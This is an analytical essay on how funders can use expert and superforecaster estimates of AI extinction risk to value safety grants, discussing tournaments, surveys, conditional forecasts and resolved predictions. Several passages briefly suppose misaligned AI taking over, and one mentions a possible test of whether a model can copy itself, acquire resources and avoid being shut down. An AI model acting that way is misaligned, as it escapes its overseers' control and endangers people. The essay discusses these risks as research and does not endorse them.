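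Until someone runs that test on the tournament's participants, we can't rule out that the error in both medians is much larger than the eightfold gap between the groups. During the tournament, the experts' median fell by 300 basis points and the superforecasters' by 12, both much larger changes than a single basis point. Asking people for the total risk with and without a project, and subtracting one answer from the other, would therefore mostly measure noise.

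### Calculating the reduction

An analyst can estimate a change of one basis point by multiplying quantities that are large enough to think about. Suppose that the risk is 3% and that a fifth of it comes from one kind of accident. A project has a 5% chance of producing a safeguard that companies adopt, and the safeguard would prevent a third of those accidents. Then *f*, the fraction of the risk that the project removes, is 0.2 × 0.05 × 1/3, or 1/300, and the project reduces the risk by one basis point.

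If each of the four inputs is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of four. A project with an estimated cost of $100 million per basis point could easily cost $25 million or $400 million. That range is wide, but it would be just as wide for a larger reduction. When a funder compares two projects that address the same risk, any error in *r* affects both equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, but errors in *f* do not cancel.

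A commenter on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor questioned whether the baseline means anything for AI. The meaning of "no mitigation" is clear for asteroids, because people do not cause the impacts. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so a forecast of the risk without any safety work describes a world that could hardly exist. This is a serious problem for valuing the whole field of AI safety, but a smaller one for valuing a single grant, where the baseline is the world without that grant but with everyone else's work.

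The best attempt so far to forecast *f* concerns biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then revised the estimate under various assumptions.

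| Supposition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from getting around their models' restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the package removes 0.85 of the 1.25 percentage points of annual risk, which makes *f* 68%. In that scenario, a campaign that made the package one percentage point more likely would remove 0.85 basis points of annual risk. Most of the epidemics in question would come nowhere near ending humanity, so the funding bars for existential risk do not apply to them. But the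 study shows that experts will give a number for *f* when asked.

The study gives some reason for caution about whether the number is right. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecast were reliable, estimates of the epidemic risk should then have risen towards 1.5%.

Forecasts apparently did not rise after the virology result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were a different panel, and some may not have known about the virology result. The earlier participants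 may also have raised their estimates because they took early success on the test as a sign of much faster progress in AI generally.

The later survey also tested whether forecasters can predict an effect. The nonprofit Active Site had randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete the three core tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the first group (about five people) and 5.2% of the second (about four) completed them. These numbers are too small to rule out that AI doubled the novices' chances, but the forecasters greatly overestimated how many would succeed with AI.

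After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Combining trials with forecasts in this way is probably the most promising way to estimate *f*. A trial can measure the effect on something observable, such as success in the laboratory, so forecasters have to judge only how that effect changes the risk of disaster.

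### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. A funder wants to know what effect the second event would have, which may be quite different. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an election. If voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, a Democratic victory will predict a bad economy the following year even if the party doesn't harm it.

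Regulation of AI could easily follow the same pattern, because governments may act only after something frightening has happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be hard to control. The risk of extinction is 10% if it does and 1% if it does not. A law would cut the risk by a tenth in either case, to 9% or 0.9%. The chance that governments pass the law is 80% if AI is hard to control and 10% if it is not. An accurate forecaster would then give a 6.3% chance of extinction if the law passes and 1.5% if it does not. Someone who read the difference as the law's effect would conclude that the law roughly quadruples the risk.

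The Forecasting Research Institute now collects conditional forecasts from AI models on a dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), where several leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities every week. The launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives four models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity as 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The decimal places overstate the precision, since the individual models' forecasts for 2050 ran from 1.5% to 7.5%, a spread of 600 basis points.

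The models also forecast how the best AI system would score on an index of capabilities six months later. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. A policy that slowed AI down by the same amount would not necessarily remove those 20 basis points, because a high score might be a sign of heavier investment or fiercer competition, which could be dangerous in themselves and which the policy might not change. The same caution applies to the preliminary forecasts the institute has collected that suppose particular policies.

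Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to thought the models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected them to improve gradually. A new benchmark was due within a few months.

He also describes how to turn conditional forecasts into causal ones by holding the other relevant facts fixed. In the example of the law, a forecaster who first supposes that AI is hard to control will give 9% with the law and 10% without it, and the difference is the law's true effect. Ten such yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI model. At least one company is trying something similar, though there are no studies of how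 well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a fact that matters, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all.

The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to test whether AI models can make causal forecasts. Researchers can replay a saved game as many times as they like to see the range of possible outcomes, which they can't do with real history. They can also change one thing, replay the game, and compare the effect with a model's prediction. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but thinks that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions may be similar in both. The test will be most useful for large effects, because verifying that a change in the game moved a 3% risk by one basis point would take tens of millions of replays.

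## Which group's estimate to use

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, so a funder who wants to favour one group has to rely on indirect evidence. In 2023 the superforecasters' main advantage was their record of predicting political and economic events. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower risk estimates, and there is some evidence that people with this skill make better short-run forecasts. One commenter on Hadshar's post argued that extinction by AI is partly a geopolitical question, because the AI would have to defeat states with armies, and that people who build language models have no special knowledge of how that would go.

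The experts had the advantage of knowing the field. Another commenter pointed out that most people have followed politics in the news for years, and that wars and elections have long histories that provide base rates. Advanced AI has no such history, so general forecasting skill may count for less. One superforecaster, who was more worried than most, wrote that many of the others took recent progress for the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. A skeptical participant complained that most people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

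Scott Alexander discussed the results in an essay, released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast as *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He thought that tournaments of this kind seemed trustworthy, and found it awkward that both groups' estimates were so far below his own. He wondered whether superforecasters leaned low because nobody collects a prize after extinction, and whether experts were protecting their reputations. He also doubted that a few months of discussion, shared with dozens of other questions, was enough for people new to the arguments about AI. He concluded, half-jokingly, that since neither group changed its view after learning that the other disagreed, both had in effect endorsed keeping one's own view. But at least one of the two groups must be badly wrong, so their stubbornness is a poor example to follow.

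### Who took part, and how hard they tried

Both groups were unusual samples. About 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People tend to choose this work because they already think the risk is large, so the experts' median estimate is probably higher than the median among AI researchers in general. Half of the experts then dropped out, and one commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

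The superforecasters may also have varied in skill. One participant believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he was "really not" one, and another thought the selection was not very strict. Some forecasters with excellent records gave much higher numbers. Samotsvety, a forecasting team that includes several superforecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover need not mean extinction, and the team has ties to effective altruism, but its estimate shows that skilled forecasters do not always estimate a low risk.

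Participants also complained that others put in little effort. A member of one team said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and that one of those who did held that humanity could not end unless God decided it. Someone in another team forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. A few absurd answers hardly affect a median, but if many people were not paying attention, we can learn little about the arguments from the participants' failure to agree.

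The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in an eight-week follow-up with sceptical and concerned participants in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters, and all 11 concerned participants were domain experts. They read, wrote and held video calls, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the institute reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. The institute had chosen these people because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than most, but low effort no longer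 looks like the main explanation.

### Anchoring and the reviewers' criticisms

The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. A commenter suggested that the experts had stayed close to these figures, while the superforecasters noticed that most came from one community and discounted them. The experts' median did start at 6%, but many of them would have known the published estimates anyway, and the list may have lowered some forecasts. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, thought that others treated Ord's 10% as the extreme position and did not want to exceed it. If the list also raised the superforecasters' forecasts, their median without it would have been below 0.38%. Anchoring therefore makes both medians less reliable without showing which is closer to the truth.

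Two reviewers raised the same problem in The Unjournal's public peer reviews of the institute's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2* (2024). *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the report with the later journal article, quotes a summary of these reviews. Besides anchoring, the summary includes questions about whether the choice of experts was reasonable and whether dropouts biased the results. It also includes criticisms of the lack of training for participants, the way the report combined forecasts, and confidence intervals that did not capture the uncertainty properly.

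The last criticism matters for anyone who uses the medians as inputs. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval was only about twice the lower end. This interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people. It doesn't account for the possibility that the whole group is wrong, which is the uncertainty a funder cares about.

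Michael Dickens argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that none of the published aggregates looks reliable. There is little evidence that people who are good at short-run forecasts are good at long-run ones, and the tournament's two groups finished with very different estimates. On Metaculus, one question implied a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100, while a separate series implied a 3.7% or 12% chance, depending on the method of aggregation, that the population would fall by more than 95%. Forecasters there had little incentive to answer such questions well. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047 but not to automate all human labour until 2116. They also rated extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI as more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, which is logically impossible.

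The Metaculus figures are less contradictory than Dickens suggests, because a 95% fall in population would leave some 400 million people alive. The survey answers are harder to defend. Dickens trusts his own estimates more, including 50% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, though he calls them poorly thought out. But one person's estimate has no better track record than the aggregates, and it isn't averaged with other people's estimates, whose errors could offset its own.

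### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (a count that presumably treats each date within a question separately). Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

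The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
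| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four events were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so it is safer to treat them as one event, which favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1.

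Experts on climate technology did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only in AI. Some of the AI experts' success may therefore come from a general tendency among experts to expect fast change in their own field.

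The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This weakens one argument for the superforecasters' estimates, which is that participants who predicted others' answers well gave lower risks and deserve more trust because they are also more accurate in the short run. If so, the most accurate participants should also have given lower risks, and they did not. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

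More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts also made large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

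Todd's comparison is informal and built partly around his own forecasts. He also found that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. People can evidently underestimate what AI systems can do and still be right about how slowly AI changes the world.

Suppose a funder with equal initial confidence in the two groups applies the 2.5-to-1 evidence directly to their forecasts of extinction. The experts' weight rises from 50% to 72%, and the expected baseline rises from 1.69% to 2.26%. The example project's cost falls from $59 million to $44 million per basis point. The change is modest because the experts' forecast already dominated the average. Even this change depends on the assumption that someone who is better at forecasting benchmarks is better at forecasting extinction to the same degree.

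### From faster progress to a higher risk

That assumption becomes easier to judge if one splits the risk into two parts:

risk of extinction = chance that advanced AI arrives × chance of extinction if it does

Benchmark results bear mainly on the first part. The tournament's closing survey allows a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement it explains.

| Supposition | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | AI experts: extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
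|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Dividing the top row by the second gives the highest chance of general intelligence by 2070 that is consistent with each group's answers, 22.5% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. These chances differ by a factor of only 1.5, so if both groups were certain it would arrive by then, the gap between them would narrow only from ninefold to sixfold. For transformative AI, defined here as AI that makes world output in some year more than 15% higher than in any earlier year, the same division gives 22.5% and 67%, and certainty would narrow the gap to threefold. Faster progress can therefore close between about a fifth and a half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is rough, because only about 20 experts answered and medians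 need not multiply as one person's probabilities do.

The tournament's forecasts of dates support the same conclusion. The groups' median dates for advanced AI were 2060 and 2046, so both thought it at least 50% likely by 2100. Their probabilities of arrival by then can differ by at most a factor of two, so the remaining difference, at least fourfold, must come from what they expected to happen afterwards. These dates are hard to reconcile with the 22.5% above, perhaps because the survey defined general intelligence more demandingly. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also reports that Ajeya Cotra's model, which predicts transformative AI from trends in computing, gave earlier dates with the tournament's inputs than the superforecasters gave when asked directly. Events since 2022 have probably undermined this extra scepticism about timing more than the superforecasters'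 other views.

An early arrival of AI would also leave more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. With the deadline extended to 2200, and still assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% to 3% and the experts' from 6% to 7%. If risk builds up at those rates and AI arrives 20 years earlier than the respondents had in mind, the estimates for 2100 become about 1.4% and 6.2%, so the experts' estimate is about 4.4 times the superforecasters'.

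In the 2023 follow-up, differences over when powerful AI would arrive explained even less of the disagreement about catastrophe this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by these figures gives about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, a gap of more than 170-fold. The groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about how quickly powerful AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date for this was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

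The participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. Progress on many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong candidates. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But on average, the answer to one of the best questions would close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. A gold medal in mathematics is evidence of AI arriving earlier, but not the evidence of dangerous behaviour that the sceptics were asking for.

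### Experts' estimates in 2026

The two groups' expectations about when artificial general intelligence will arrive have since converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey by its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming that happens, the experts expected it by 2050 and the superforecasters by 2047.

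According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The panel defines a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, so these figures are not directly comparable to the tournament experts' 3% for extinction by 2100. The tournament defined catastrophe in almost the same way, and its AI experts gave 12% by 2100 and its superforecasters 2.13%. The panel's 5% lies between the two. For catastrophes from all causes, the panel's experts gave 10%, close to the tournament superforecasters' 9% and half the tournament experts' 20%.

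The panel's experts are different people from the tournament's, so the fall from 12% to 5% does not mean that anyone became less worried. But it came after four years of unexpectedly fast progress, and it is what we would expect if the tournament had recruited unusually worried experts. The panel's superforecasters also take AI risk seriously. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%.

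To use the panel's estimate as a baseline for extinction, a funder has to guess what share of catastrophes would end in extinction. In the tournament, superforecasters' forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 18% of their forecast of AI catastrophe, and experts' was 25% of theirs. Applying these shares to the panel's 5% gives an extinction risk of about 0.9% to 1.25%, so the example project costs between $80 million and $112 million per basis point.

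This baseline depends heavily on how fast AI improves over the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' forecasts under two scenarios for 2030. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Many of them argued that governments and society would have less time to adapt in the rapid scenario. With the same shares as before, the risk of extinction is roughly 0.4% to 0.5% in the slow scenario and 1.8% to 2.5% in the rapid one. A funder's view of AI progress over the next few years can therefore change the baseline about fivefold, almost as much as the choice between the tournament's two groups.
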